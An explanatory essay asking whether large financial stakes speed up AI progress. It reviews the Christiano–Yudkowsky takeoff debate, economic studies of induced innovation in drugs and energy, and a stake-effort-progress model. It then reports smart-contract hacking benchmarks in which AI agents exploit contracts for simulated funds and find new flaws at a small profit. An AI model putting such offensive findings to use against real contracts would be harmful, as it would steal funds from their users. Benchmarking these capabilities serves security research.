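# Do large financial rewards speed up AI progress? Evidence from hacking, trading, coding, driving, medicine and games

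## The claim that money speeds up AI progress, and the reasoning behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve at very different rates across tasks. A program may go from clumsy to better than any human at a board game within a few years, while another, with far more people working on it, still cannot do its job unsupervised. Forecasters need some way to guess which abilities will come next, and a common guess is that AI will improve soonest at the tasks where good performance pays best. On this view, hacking and financial trading should be among the early ones, because a system that does either well can earn money for its owner more or less directly.

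The claim is that a large financial stake in a domain draws effort to it, that this effort produces capability progress, and that the progress comes sooner than it would have without the stake. A domain is a kind of task on which people build or test AI systems, such as driving or trading. The financial stake is the money that whoever performs the task well can expect to keep, which may be a small part of what the work is worth to everyone else. Effort means the researchers, computing power, data and training tasks that go into improving AI in the domain, and capability progress means improvement in what the systems can do.

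Each step in this reasoning can fail. A valuable task may attract nobody if competitors or regulators will take most of the gain. People can work on a problem for years and make little progress. A domain with a lot of money at stake can also improve as a by-product of work people did for other reasons, in which case the money doesn't explain the progress. This last failure is the easiest to miss, because fast progress in a domain with large rewards seems to support the claim whatever caused it.

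### What money can buy

A developer with money can hire staff, buy or rent computing power, collect data and pay for training tasks. Some of these are easier to increase with money than others. Factory output limits the supply of chips. Experienced researchers are scarce, and a firm that wants more of them this year mostly has to hire them away from other firms. Some data can't be bought because it doesn't exist yet, such as ten years of results from a medical trial that began last spring.

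Training tasks matter because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle often repeats a very large number of times. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, but every attempt needs a score. Scoring is simple for a game of Go, which ends with a winner, or for code that passes or fails its tests. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and the outcome may have had other causes. Money can pay engineers to write tasks with automatic scoring and experts to grade answers, but it can do little to make real-world results arrive sooner. Checkability, meaning how cheaply, quickly and reliably a machine can check whether an attempt succeeded, is therefore the main alternative to money as an explanation of which domains progress fast.

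Two other factors complicate the link between stake and speed. The first is that some domains are adversarial, meaning that success depends on beating an opponent who adapts, such as a defender who patches the flaw, a rival trader who copies the strategy, or another player in a game. A system in such a domain can improve a great deal and earn no more than before, because its opponents improved too. The second is spill-over, which is progress in one domain that comes from work on another domain or on general-purpose models. For example, a company that trains a large language model to write better code may also make it better at breaking into computers, without spending anything on that.

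"Progress" can mean either capability or deployment, which is the use of a system by customers or others. A car that drives itself well on a test route shows capability, but deployment would mean carrying paying passengers across a city. Deployment depends on law, insurance, habit and price, and it can lag capability by years. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, unless the source gives another rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. Researchers often describe the growth of the time horizon by its doubling time. If the best model has a time horizon of one hour and the doubling time is four months, the best model a year later will have a horizon of eight hours.

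### Christiano: valuable abilities attract investment early

The fullest argument about how investment affects AI progress came up in a debate between Paul Christiano, who formerly worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were mainly debating how abruptly AI will transform the world. Christiano argued for a gradual transformation in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Yudkowsky responded to it passage by passage in September 2021, and the two then debated it in an online chat, published as *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021). By gradual, Christiano means that world output will complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

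His argument depends on investors seeking profit. If someone can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train a system that would only transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one. As long as many people are looking for profit and a slightly worse version is worth nearly as much, the worse version appears first, and AI capabilities improve gradually, without sudden jumps.

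In a later group discussion (Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, 2021), Christiano reduced the argument to the beliefs that it generally takes a lot of work to get anything done in technology and that bigger returns generally bring more people to the work. He called the first a strong empirical fact about technology and the second a slightly weaker one about sociology.

One objection is that evolution produced humans from something like a chimpanzee with rather small changes to the brain and enormous changes in ability. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. He argues that whatever a process optimizes improves steadily, while other features can change suddenly. AI developers will optimize for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve steadily. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's account of the debate,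 offers the comparison of a company that has never had a sales department. Its sales would jump as soon as it set one up, but only a company unusually careless about profit would have gone without one.

Christiano's hardest case is Go, the board game at which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the best human players, Lee Sedol, in 2016. He worked through the numbers a week later in a second exchange, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021). Before DeepMind arrived, Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. By DeepMind's estimate, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken sixteen years at the old rate but took about five, so AlphaZero was about eleven years ahead of the trend. Christiano reduced this figure to account for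 faster hardware, and again because having programs play against themselves tends to exaggerate such gaps. His final estimate was about ten years, twice what he had first conceded.

He did not think the result damaged his view, because hardly anyone had been investing in Go. A single programmer could hold the record until a large laboratory took an interest. He said big jumps happen when work moves from individual programmers to large laboratories, and become rarer as more money and people enter the field.

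This makes it awkward to use Christiano's argument to show that money speeds up AI progress. He argues that heavy investment makes progress smooth, but also that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them, and that fast local progress is most common where there has not yet been much attention. The two ideas are consistent if progress depends on how quickly effort in a domain grows. A sudden increase in funding for a neglected problem should produce a burst of progress, whereas a domain that has been well funded for decades has already used up its easy gains. Christiano accepts this implication at the largest scale too, and says his forecast would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

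### Yudkowsky: the market does not price ideas that nobody has had

Yudkowsky accepts that people want profits but doubts that they know where to look for them. He calls Christiano's picture "perfectly anti-Thielian", after the investor Peter Thiel, who holds that innovators depend on secrets, meaning facts that can be discovered but that few people yet know. Progress can be as smooth as Christiano expects only if no important secrets remain on the way to powerful AI. Every profitable approach would already have several investors, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the decisive one before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks this fairly describes a few industries, such as chipmaking, where many competitors make small improvements that add up, but he denies that it is normal for technology.

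His examples are inventions that came from the edge of a large field. The Wright brothers' aeroplane owed little to the money others were spending on transport. The first nuclear reactor was a small project compared with military research as a whole. When AlphaGo appeared, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was trying to build anything like it. He says advances very often come from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

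Yudkowsky also argued from financial markets, which have far more participants than AI research and are much easier to enter. In the week of the second exchange, prices were swinging over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer he had been reading about several weeks earlier. If traders respond late to news that is already public, he saw no reason why AI investors should respond early to discoveries still to come. Christiano noted that the market had fallen by only 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% in the previous two weeks. The example is also weaker than it looks, because a price can drop sharply when a danger everyone already knew about becomes more likely.

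Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the same point without assuming that traders are slow. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he argued that even traders in a perfectly efficient market are not omniscient, and undiscovered facts of physics can still surprise them. Somebody in 1800 who knew everyone's investments perfectly could not have worked out from them how hard it would be to build a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky also questions whether effort turns into progress as readily as Christiano assumes. He says research sometimes takes 20 or even 200 people, but core research teams often do not scale well past about 50. Beyond that size, more money could pay for more researchers but add little progress.

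Christiano responds to the historical cases. He argues that so few people worked on the Wright brothers' machine because it had to become much better before it mattered commercially. As aircraft became valuable, an industry grew around them and they improved gradually, as he would expect. He concedes more on the atomic bomb, which he places closer to Yudkowsky's end of the range than almost any other technology. Still, the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, and he doesn't think it was a coincidence that the United States, which built it, accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. The project took a couple of percent of US munitions spending.

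Those figures are consistent with both men's views. The bomb was a small investment in an odd idea compared with all military research, but a gigantic one compared with any other physics project. Similarly, AlphaGo came from a crowded field if the field is software, but a nearly empty one if it is Go. Much of the disagreement depends on where one draws the boundary, and history does not settle that. Alexander lists each side's favourite examples (Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers for Yudkowsky; chess programs, ships, computers and world output for Christiano) and complains that a debater can get whatever result he wants by choosing his comparisons. The practical lesson for forecasters is to define the domain, and count the money in it, before looking at how fast it progressed.

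### What the two views predict for profitable domains

Christiano's view leads to fairly definite forecasts. In 2021 he guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would climb quickly to somewhere under $10 million a year and then double every year. He put the value of machine translation at about $100 million a year and expected its annual growth to be closer to twofold than tenfold. More generally, he expected almost all AI profits to come from areas that had been nearly as profitable a few years before. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than was spent on it, although he allows that a tenfold return is unremarkable in a case chosen because it succeeded.

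Yudkowsky offers no such curve. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. When pressed on where income was most likely to jump, he named lightly regulated businesses, including coding assistants and romantic chatbots. Elsewhere he expects law and bureaucracy to cancel out the gains. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but the manufacturer then waits years for permission to sell it. Christiano responded by listing things that regulators mostly leave alone, including factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added logistics and the design of hardware and software.

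That part of the argument is mostly about deployment, but it also affects the first link of the chain, because investors who expect a regulator to keep a product off the market for ten years have less reason to pay for research on it. A domain where people spend a lot today can therefore offer little reward to a newcomer with a better machine. Competition has a similar effect. Yudkowsky pointed out that where several firms sell coding assistants, their earnings may fall well short of the value they produce, and may not rise much as the technology improves.

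One exchange in Yudkowsky and Christiano tests the first link, that large profits attract effort. Christiano estimated that the chipmaker Nvidia was selling its processors at about ten times what they would otherwise fetch. A margin like that should bring in competitors, and he predicted that Nvidia could not keep it. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete more aggressively for this market. He explained the slow response by saying that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much until recently. That may be right, but it means that even a very large margin can go unchallenged for some years, which is a long time in AI.

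The two men found it hard to turn any of this into bets because both expected the next few years to look like a continuation of the last few. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that involves almost no money. Yudkowsky thought an AI win was somewhat more likely than the other man did.

### When money only moves effort around

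Another objection is that although profit attracts effort, that effort may come from other useful work. Christiano imagined investment growing until the main constraint was the supply of skilled labour, and he thought AI could reach revenues of a few hundred billion dollars a year largely through companies redirecting research they were already paying for. If the supply of good researchers is fixed in the short run, a company that puts fifty of them on trading systems has taken them from something else. Trading systems then improve sooner, but the other work is delayed. AI progress overall may not speed up, and it may even slow if the researchers left a problem whose solution would have helped in many domains.

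Even if profits only move existing chips and researchers between domains, they can still help predict whether AI will get better at finding software flaws before it gets better at, say, teaching, because the order in which domains improve would still follow the money. But rising profits would make AI in general arrive earlier only if they enlarged the supply of chips and researchers, or paid for work on general models that improves AI in many domains. They plausibly do this over a decade, as companies build chip factories and more students choose to study AI. Whether they do it over a year or two is much less clear.

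Because of spill-over, people can also forecast rapid progress in a lucrative domain for reasons other than its rewards. In "What will GPT-2030 look like?" (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that language models would be superhuman at hacking by 2030. He expected hacking to improve along with general coding ability, and he thought models could search large bodies of code for weaknesses more thoroughly, and on a larger scale, than people can. Money affects his forecast only indirectly, through the growth in computing power and data on which his projections depend. Even if models become superhuman at hacking by 2030, as he predicted, that would be poor evidence that the rewards of hacking caused it.

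### Seven domains for comparison

Seven cases allow a better comparison than the analogies of 2021, because they differ in the size of the stake, whether there is an opponent, and how quickly AI has improved. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, and a flaw in one can pay its finder, or a thief, almost at once. Flaws in ordinary software are also worth money, but how much a discovery earns depends on attackers, defenders and prize sponsors. Writing software has the most paying customers and no opponent. Financial trading offers the largest direct reward and has the rivals who adapt fastest. Self-driving cars took heavy investment and a long time. Drug discovery serves a large market, but years pass between an attempt and its result. The seventh case groups games, protein structure prediction and mathematics, where progress was fast and the sums at stake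 were small. It serves as a control, because a sample of only highly rewarded domains could not show how much of their progress would have happened without the money.

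## What economists have measured about money and invention

Economists have studied the link between money and invention for most of a century, mainly in drugs, energy and industrial machinery. Their evidence bears on two steps in the reasoning about AI, whether larger rewards attract more effort and whether more effort brings more progress. They usually report their results as elasticities. For example, the elasticity of drug discovery with respect to market size is the percentage by which the number of new drugs rises when the market grows by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means that the two grow in proportion, and one close to zero means that market size makes little difference.

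### Demand for inventions and the supply of them

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. For example, if wages rise faster than the price of machines, people will invent machines that save labour. Economists call this induced innovation. Hicks was mostly concerned with what kinds of things people invent, which is also what a forecaster comparing AI domains wants to know.

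In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Jacob Schmookler compared patents with investment and sales in American industries such as the railways. He found that patenting tended to follow demand as it rose and fell, and argued that sales mostly drove invention rather than the reverse. He titled two chapters "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market".

Nathan Rosenberg replied in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974) that demand cannot produce inventions that science does not yet make possible. People wanted cures for infectious diseases for centuries and would have paid for them, but doctors had few to offer until bacteriology explained what caused the diseases. In 1979 he and David Mowery reviewed the studies that economists cited in favour of demand, and objected that many of them treated any human need as demand. Every successful product meets some need,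 so researchers who look for a need behind each success will always find one. Yudkowsky's claim that markets cannot price undiscovered ideas is close to Rosenberg's position, and Christiano's view is closer to Schmookler's.

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004), which also supplies one of the main measurements, includes a small model of drug research that shows how both sides can be right. Any firm can do research on any category of drug, and each dollar of research spending brings δ discoveries a year on average. A discovery earns its owner a profit of π a year until another firm finds something better, which happens at a rate of n per year. With an interest rate of r, owning the best drug is worth π/(r + n). Firms keep entering until a dollar of research returns a dollar, so δπ/(r + n) = 1. Rearranging gives n = δπ − r, or zero if that is negative.

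Profit in this model is proportional to market size, so the rate of discovery depends on market size multiplied by the productivity of research. Doubling the market speeds up discovery a lot where research is productive. Where δ is very low, δπ may still be below r after the doubling, in which case nobody does any research. Acemoglu and Linn say that only data can settle which factor accounts for more of the difference between drug categories.

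### Market size and new drugs

The effect of market size on invention is hard to measure because a good drug creates much of its own market. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population. They worked out how much people of each age used each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the potential market changed with the number and income of people in each age group. Over about thirty years, as the baby-boom generation grew older, the potential market shrank for drugs used by the young and grew for drugs used by the middle-aged, for reasons unrelated to the state of pharmacology. A potential market 1% larger went with about 6% more new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, including generic copies, and about 4% more non-generic ones. For the 442 drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase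 was 4 to 6%.

An elasticity of 4 is very high. Taken literally, it means that if a market grew by half, it would get five times as many new drugs. The figure is so high largely because Acemoglu and Linn measured the potential market, and their data suggest that actual sales rise by about 4% when the potential market rises by 1%. Relative to actual sales, the elasticity is perhaps 1 to 1.5, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to sales.

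Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues estimated a much lower elasticity of 0.23 in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014). They used sales of patented drugs in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 to project each drug's sales over its whole commercial life, and counted the new chemical compounds in each drug class over four-year periods. To isolate demand that the new drugs had not created themselves, they used population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases. The 0.23 is an average across drug classes that respond differently. When they assumed the same elasticity for every class, they got estimates from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the method.

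With an elasticity of 0.23, a market 10% larger yields about 2.3% more new drugs, and one extra drug requires about $2.5 billion in additional revenue over its lifetime. Dubois and colleagues compared the $2.5 billion with the cost of developing a drug, which was about $800 million to $1 billion at the time. Production and marketing take about half of revenue, so a company would need $1.6 to $2 billion in revenue to break even, which is a little less than their estimate but of the same order of magnitude.

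The two results are closer than they look. Dubois and colleagues compare their figure with an elasticity of 4, which they treat as a response to revenue and find implausible because it would imply that each additional drug costs less to discover than the one before. But the 4 is a response to the potential market, and converting it to actual sales narrows the gap from more than seventeenfold to between fourfold and sevenfold. Other differences may account for the rest. Acemoglu and Linn counted American approvals, while Dubois and colleagues counted launches over a different period and across countries that include some with strict price controls and lower margins. In the model that Acemoglu and Linn use, the best drug takes its entire market, but Dubois and colleagues point out that real drugs usually share a market and push one another's prices down. In the simplest version of their own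 model, the number of drugs grows only with the square root of potential demand, because each new drug makes the next less profitable.

Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes. The lower estimate is probably the better guide to how discovery responds to revenue, partly because Dubois and colleagues report that most earlier estimates for new drugs were around 0.5.

Estimates also depend on which stage of the work economists measure. In 2006 the US government began subsidising prescription drugs for older people under a programme called Medicare Part D. According to Dubois and colleagues, a study by Blume-Kohout and Sood found that early-stage clinical trials then rose by 2.8% for each 1% increase in market size. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, found no effect of market size on biomedical research in the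 decade after the change. The larger market led companies to test more possible drugs, but apparently didn't increase the research from which later drugs come. The additional trials may not produce many additional drugs either, because companies presumably test their most promising compounds first. Forecasters should likewise allow for the possibility that higher spending on AI in a domain will produce little additional progress.

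### Energy prices and patents

Energy offers a second test, because oil and gas prices often change for reasons unrelated to engineering, and higher prices make energy-saving inventions more valuable. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994. He also accounted for the quality of the knowledge inventors could draw on, which he estimated from how often later patents cited earlier ones. Both energy prices and the quality of knowledge had strong positive effects on patenting, and leaving out the quality of knowledge distorted the results. This supports both Hicks and Rosenberg, and suggests that the size of the reward is not enough to explain progress.

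Ley, Stucki and Woerter measured how green invention responded to energy prices, using industry data for 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, the number of green inventions was 3.4% higher, and the ratio of green inventions to others was 4.8% higher. This suggests that other inventions fell by about 1%, so some of the increase may have come from inventors switching from other work, as AI researchers might. The effect of prices also grew with time, so looking only at the year after a price rise would have underestimated it.

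Inventors don't change subject easily, though. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that very few people hold patents on both clean and dirty ways of generating electricity. They estimate that clean technology patents would rise by about a third if gas prices increased by the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that emissions cause. Most of the increase would come from inventors already working on clean technology. If AI is similar, progress in a domain that suddenly becomes valuable will depend at first on the people already working in it. But AI may differ, because a general-purpose model and the engineers who train it can move to a new domain faster than a turbine designer can become a battery chemist.

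Higher prices can also change which products companies sell without advancing the technology. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) studied air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogues from 1958 to 1993. *Fueling the innovative process*, a later paper on oil prices and car technology, reports that they found little sign of energy prices speeding up technical change overall. But as energy became more expensive, Sears offered more of the efficient models that manufacturers already knew how to build. The AI equivalent would be a larger change in deployment than in capability.

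### Delay and diminishing returns

Two markets of the same size can attract different amounts of research if results take longer to get in one of them. Budish, Roin and Williams tested this on cancer trials in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A US patent runs for twenty years from filing, and companies usually file before they test a drug on patients, so they lose a year of protected sales for each additional year of trials. Patients with advanced cancer often die within months, so a trial can soon show whether a drug keeps them alive longer. Trials of prevention or of treatment for early cancer can take many years.

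Budish and his co-authors found that companies did less research on groups of cancer patients who survive longer, and that the pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials. In blood cancers, where regulators accept signs of success that appear sooner than changes in survival, companies did not neglect long-surviving patients in the same way. This makes it less likely that companies were simply avoiding scientifically difficult cancers. Some of the effect comes from patents, which matter less to AI developers. But slow feedback can deter investment in AI too, because it postpones revenue, and it limits how many attempts a developer can learn from in a year.

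Research also tends to get harder as a field advances. Bloom and co-authors (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results in semiconductors, farming, medicine and the whole American economy. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the economy, they estimated that research productivity fell by about 5% a year, so research effort would have to double about every thirteen years to keep growth constant.

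Bloom and co-authors measure percentage growth. A chip that improves by a constant percentage adds more transistors each year than the year before, so these figures don't mean that research achieves less and less. They show, however, that progress may slow in a domain where the stake is large but constant. Progress is more likely to keep its speed if the stake keeps growing, or if research tools improve enough to make up for the harder problems.

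In *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To*, Popp found diminishing returns in energy research within a single year as well as over time. A sudden tenfold increase in spending will therefore usually bring less than a tenfold increase in progress, even before the field has used up its easy problems. Competing teams may duplicate one another's work, and the later ones have to take less promising ideas. Returns have also diminished in computing so far. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite studies of software and AI algorithms in which past progress alone did not keep the rate of progress from falling.

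### What inventors keep, and what higher pay achieves

All of this concerns markets where inventors can charge for the result, but even there they collect only a small part of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus used company profits to estimate that innovators in the United States received about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied most inventions soon enough that customers got nearly all the gain through lower prices.

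That figure is an average, and the share must vary widely between domains. A thief who exploits a software flaw keeps most of what he takes, and information about a share price can be worth more to one trader than to society. The developer of a better teaching method may keep almost none of the value it creates. This variation is the best reason to expect hacking and trading to attract more effort than their social value justifies.

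Most of the research so far concerns companies, which respond to a bigger market by hiring people and running more projects. This differs from paying the same people more. In *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) gave online volunteers eight cards that differed in shape, size and colour, and asked them to discover by trial and error which rule divided the cards into two groups. Some rules used a single feature ("large objects go in group A"), while others had exceptions or required people to memorise every card.

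In the first experiment, 418 people had a 6%, 50% or 100% chance of a $10 bonus for a perfect score, and those with a higher chance did no better on the test. The researchers then doubled the practice, replaced the lottery with guaranteed payment, and had the same people play for both high and low stakes. In the fifth experiment, 318 people played some rounds for tickets worth $1.23 and others for tickets worth two cents. One analysis showed a possible small benefit for the harder rules, but the researchers concluded that pay had no meaningful effect in any of the five experiments. In a sixth, they displayed the rule on the screen and asked 200 people which group had more cards. This time, higher pay made people spend much longer on each answer, and they became slightly more accurate.

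The volunteers worked for minutes on a simple puzzle, and a $10 bonus was too small to hire help or buy a computer. A large market can also attract people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and some of them may have the idea that a problem needs. The result is therefore compatible with the drug and energy studies, but it suggests that paying existing researchers more will help less with a problem that needs a new idea than with one that mostly needs persistence.

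### A model of stake, effort and progress

A larger stake can draw more effort, and more effort can produce more progress. Either step can fail on its own, and a simple model shows how much each failure matters. If effort grows as the stake raised to the power a, and progress grows as effort raised to the power b, then progress grows as the stake raised to the power ab. The exponents a and b are elasticities, and multiplying them is the standard rule for a chain of effects, which Cunningham and colleagues also use in their models of AI research.

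A tenfold stake therefore multiplies the speed of progress by 10^(ab). If a = 1 and b = 0.75, progress becomes about 5.6 times as fast. If investors respond just as strongly (a = 1) but b = 0.1, because the work involves long waits or depends on science nobody has done, progress becomes only 1.26 times as fast. The table compares these examples with the elasticities above and gives, for each, the time needed for an advance that would have taken five years at the original stake.

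| Basis for the exponent | ab | Speed after a tenfold rise in stake | Time for a five-year advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs and actual sales, from Acemoglu and Linn (low end) | 1 | 10 times | 6 months |
| Example with responsive research | 0.75 | 5.6 times | 11 months |
| Typical earlier estimate for new drugs | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 19 months |
| Green inventions and energy prices, from Ley and colleagues | 0.35 | 2.2 times | 2 years 3 months |
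| New drugs and actual sales, from Dubois and colleagues | 0.23 | 1.7 times | 3 years |
| Example with unresponsive research | 0.1 | 1.26 times | 4 years |

The rows from published studies extrapolate beyond the evidence, since economists estimated those elasticities from changes much smaller than tenfold. They also use counts of drugs or patents as a stand-in for progress. Still, the range is wide enough to change a forecast. A domain with a larger stake can even progress more slowly than one with a smaller stake. If two domains would progress at the same speed at a stake of 1, one with a stake of 1,000 and ab = 0.1 progresses at twice that speed, while one with a stake of 10 and ab = 0.75 progresses at 5.6 times that speed.

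In practice, domains also start at different speeds, as Rosenberg argued, and some progress spills over from elsewhere. Suppose a domain gains 1 unit a year from its own research and 10 from general improvements in AI. With ab = 0.75, a stake ten times as large raises the gain from the domain's own research to 5.6 units and the total from 11 to 15.6. The larger stake accounts for only 4.6 of those 15.6 units, so progress speeds up by only about 40%, even though the domain's own research responded strongly.

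In adversarial domains such as hacking and trading, capability tests and earnings can give very different impressions of progress, because success also depends on the opponent's ability. Suppose an attacker of ability A succeeds against a defender of ability D in a share A/(A + D) of attempts. If they start equal, the attacker succeeds half the time. Now suppose the attacker becomes four times as able. If the defender does too, the share is 4/(4 + 4), which is still one half. If the defender's ability only doubles, the share rises to 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds. In a test against the old, unimproved defences, it would rise to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

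### The choice of domain in models of AI research

None of these studies measured a or b for AI capabilities. They counted patents, trials and drug approvals, often over decades, while AI developers can redirect computing power within weeks. The 0.23 from drug discovery therefore can't be applied to the time horizon of a coding model. The studies do give reason to expect that both exponents vary by domain and that b is low where feedback is slow.

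Three prominent recent economic models of AI don't fill this gap because they leave out the choice of research field. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how AI speeds up research in a given field with a given budget. A small improvement in machines raises the rate of progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of the cost, making them 10% better speeds up research by about 2%. An investor could use such a model to compare returns in different fields, but Jones takes the choice of field as given.

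In *The Directions of Technical Change*, Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) consider many kinds of task and ask which ones a worker will use AI for. They take the AI's strengths as given. They mention that those strengths may respond to training data and market incentives, but leave that for richer models.

The closest work, by Cunningham and colleagues, separates the narrow abilities that help improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. They suggest that fast progress might be confined to tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as mathematics and much of coding. One version of their model also includes a feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which improve AI again. They mostly leave this loop out when they calibrate the model, for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic effects to be slower.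 Even with the loop included, revenue enters the model only as a total. A billion dollars earned from trading systems would have the same effect as a billion earned from teaching software, and neither would make AI better at trading sooner than at teaching.

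## Smart contracts: software flaws with a cash value

Smart contracts do the work of exchanges, lenders and payment services without staff. People deposit cryptocurrency in them, and the code alone controls who can withdraw it. They hold more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Victims of theft usually can't reverse the transfer.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues chose smart contracts for a study of AI hacking because a flaw in a contract is worth the money it lets someone take. In November 2025, a flaw at Balancer, a trading service, let a thief take more than $120 million. To value a flaw in ordinary software, one has to guess who uses the program, what damage an attacker could do and how soon the owner will repair it. Contract code is also often public. Researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood at a past moment, let an AI system attack the copy and see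 how much money it ends up with, without touching real funds.

This makes smart contracts the clearest available test of the claim that money speeds up AI progress. But the sums at stake are large and results are about as easy to check as they could be, so either the money or the easy checking could explain fast progress.

### SCONE-bench: from $5,000 to $4.6 million

Xiao and colleagues, from the research training programmes MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, published their results in December 2025. Their benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. They tested AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and work through many steps on their own. An agent had an hour to find a flaw in a simulated copy of each contract and write a program that made money from it. Between them, ten models succeeded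 on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

A model may have read about many of these thefts in its training data, and this contamination can make it look more capable than it is. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only thefts that happened after the models' training data ended, which they dated to June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the other models. On these 34 contracts, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded 19 times and took $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best agents had exploited about 2% of the flaws and taken $5,000.

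An increase from $5,000 to $4.6 million is a factor of 920, or just under ten doublings, one every 1.2 months. Xiao and colleagues fitted a trend to all the models and found a doubling time of 1.3 months. Another year at that pace would multiply the takings by about 600, to $2.8 billion, though they expect the trend to level off. That sum is two and a half times what real attackers took in the 541 thefts since 2020 collected for a later benchmark, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

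The trend also depends on very few contracts. Two of the 19 account for 92% of the $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from 13 contracts, including $3.5 million from one. GPT-5 broke into the same contract but took only $1.12 million. The table shows how much the doubling time varies by measure.

| Measure, on thefts after the training data ended | A year earlier | Late 2025 | Doubling time |
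|---|---|---|---|
| Total simulated takings | $5,000 | $4.6 million | 1.2 months |
| Takings without the two largest contracts | $5,000 or less | about $370,000 | 1.9 months or less |
| Share of contracts exploited | 2% | 56% | 2.5 months |

Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure dollars because attackers care about money and a success rate doesn't show how well an agent collects it. Claude Opus 4.5 earned more than GPT-5 from the same flaw because it found more of the places where the flaw applied, and that is a real difference in ability. But the researchers also found that how much thieves took from a contract depended mostly on how much money it held, and had almost no correlation with the complexity of its code. A slightly better model can therefore multiply its total by exploiting one more contract that is no harder than the rest but holds far more money. The success rate is a better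 guide to capability, and it also grew extremely fast, although at 56% it cannot double again.

### Whether an AI thief would make a profit

All 405 contracts had known flaws, so breaking into them shows what an agent could steal but not whether looking for targets would be profitable. To find out, Xiao and colleagues took the 9.4 million contracts added to one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that issued a token, had public code and recent trades, and had at least $1,000 available for trading. None had a flaw that they knew of. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation.

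A single pass with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws, at an average cost of $1,738 and with average takings of $1,847, for a total profit of $218. The cost includes only the fees for using the model, not the researchers' time. About $2,500 of the takings came from one contract, so if the agent had found only that flaw, it would have lost almost $1,000. If it had found the flaw in June, when the contract held more money, it could have taken nearly $19,000.

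Other people were already looking for the same flaws. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in one contract, an anonymous outsider recovered it and returned it to its owners. A thief took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the agent had found the flaw. The simulation did not include this competition, although in practice only whoever exploits a flaw first can take the money.

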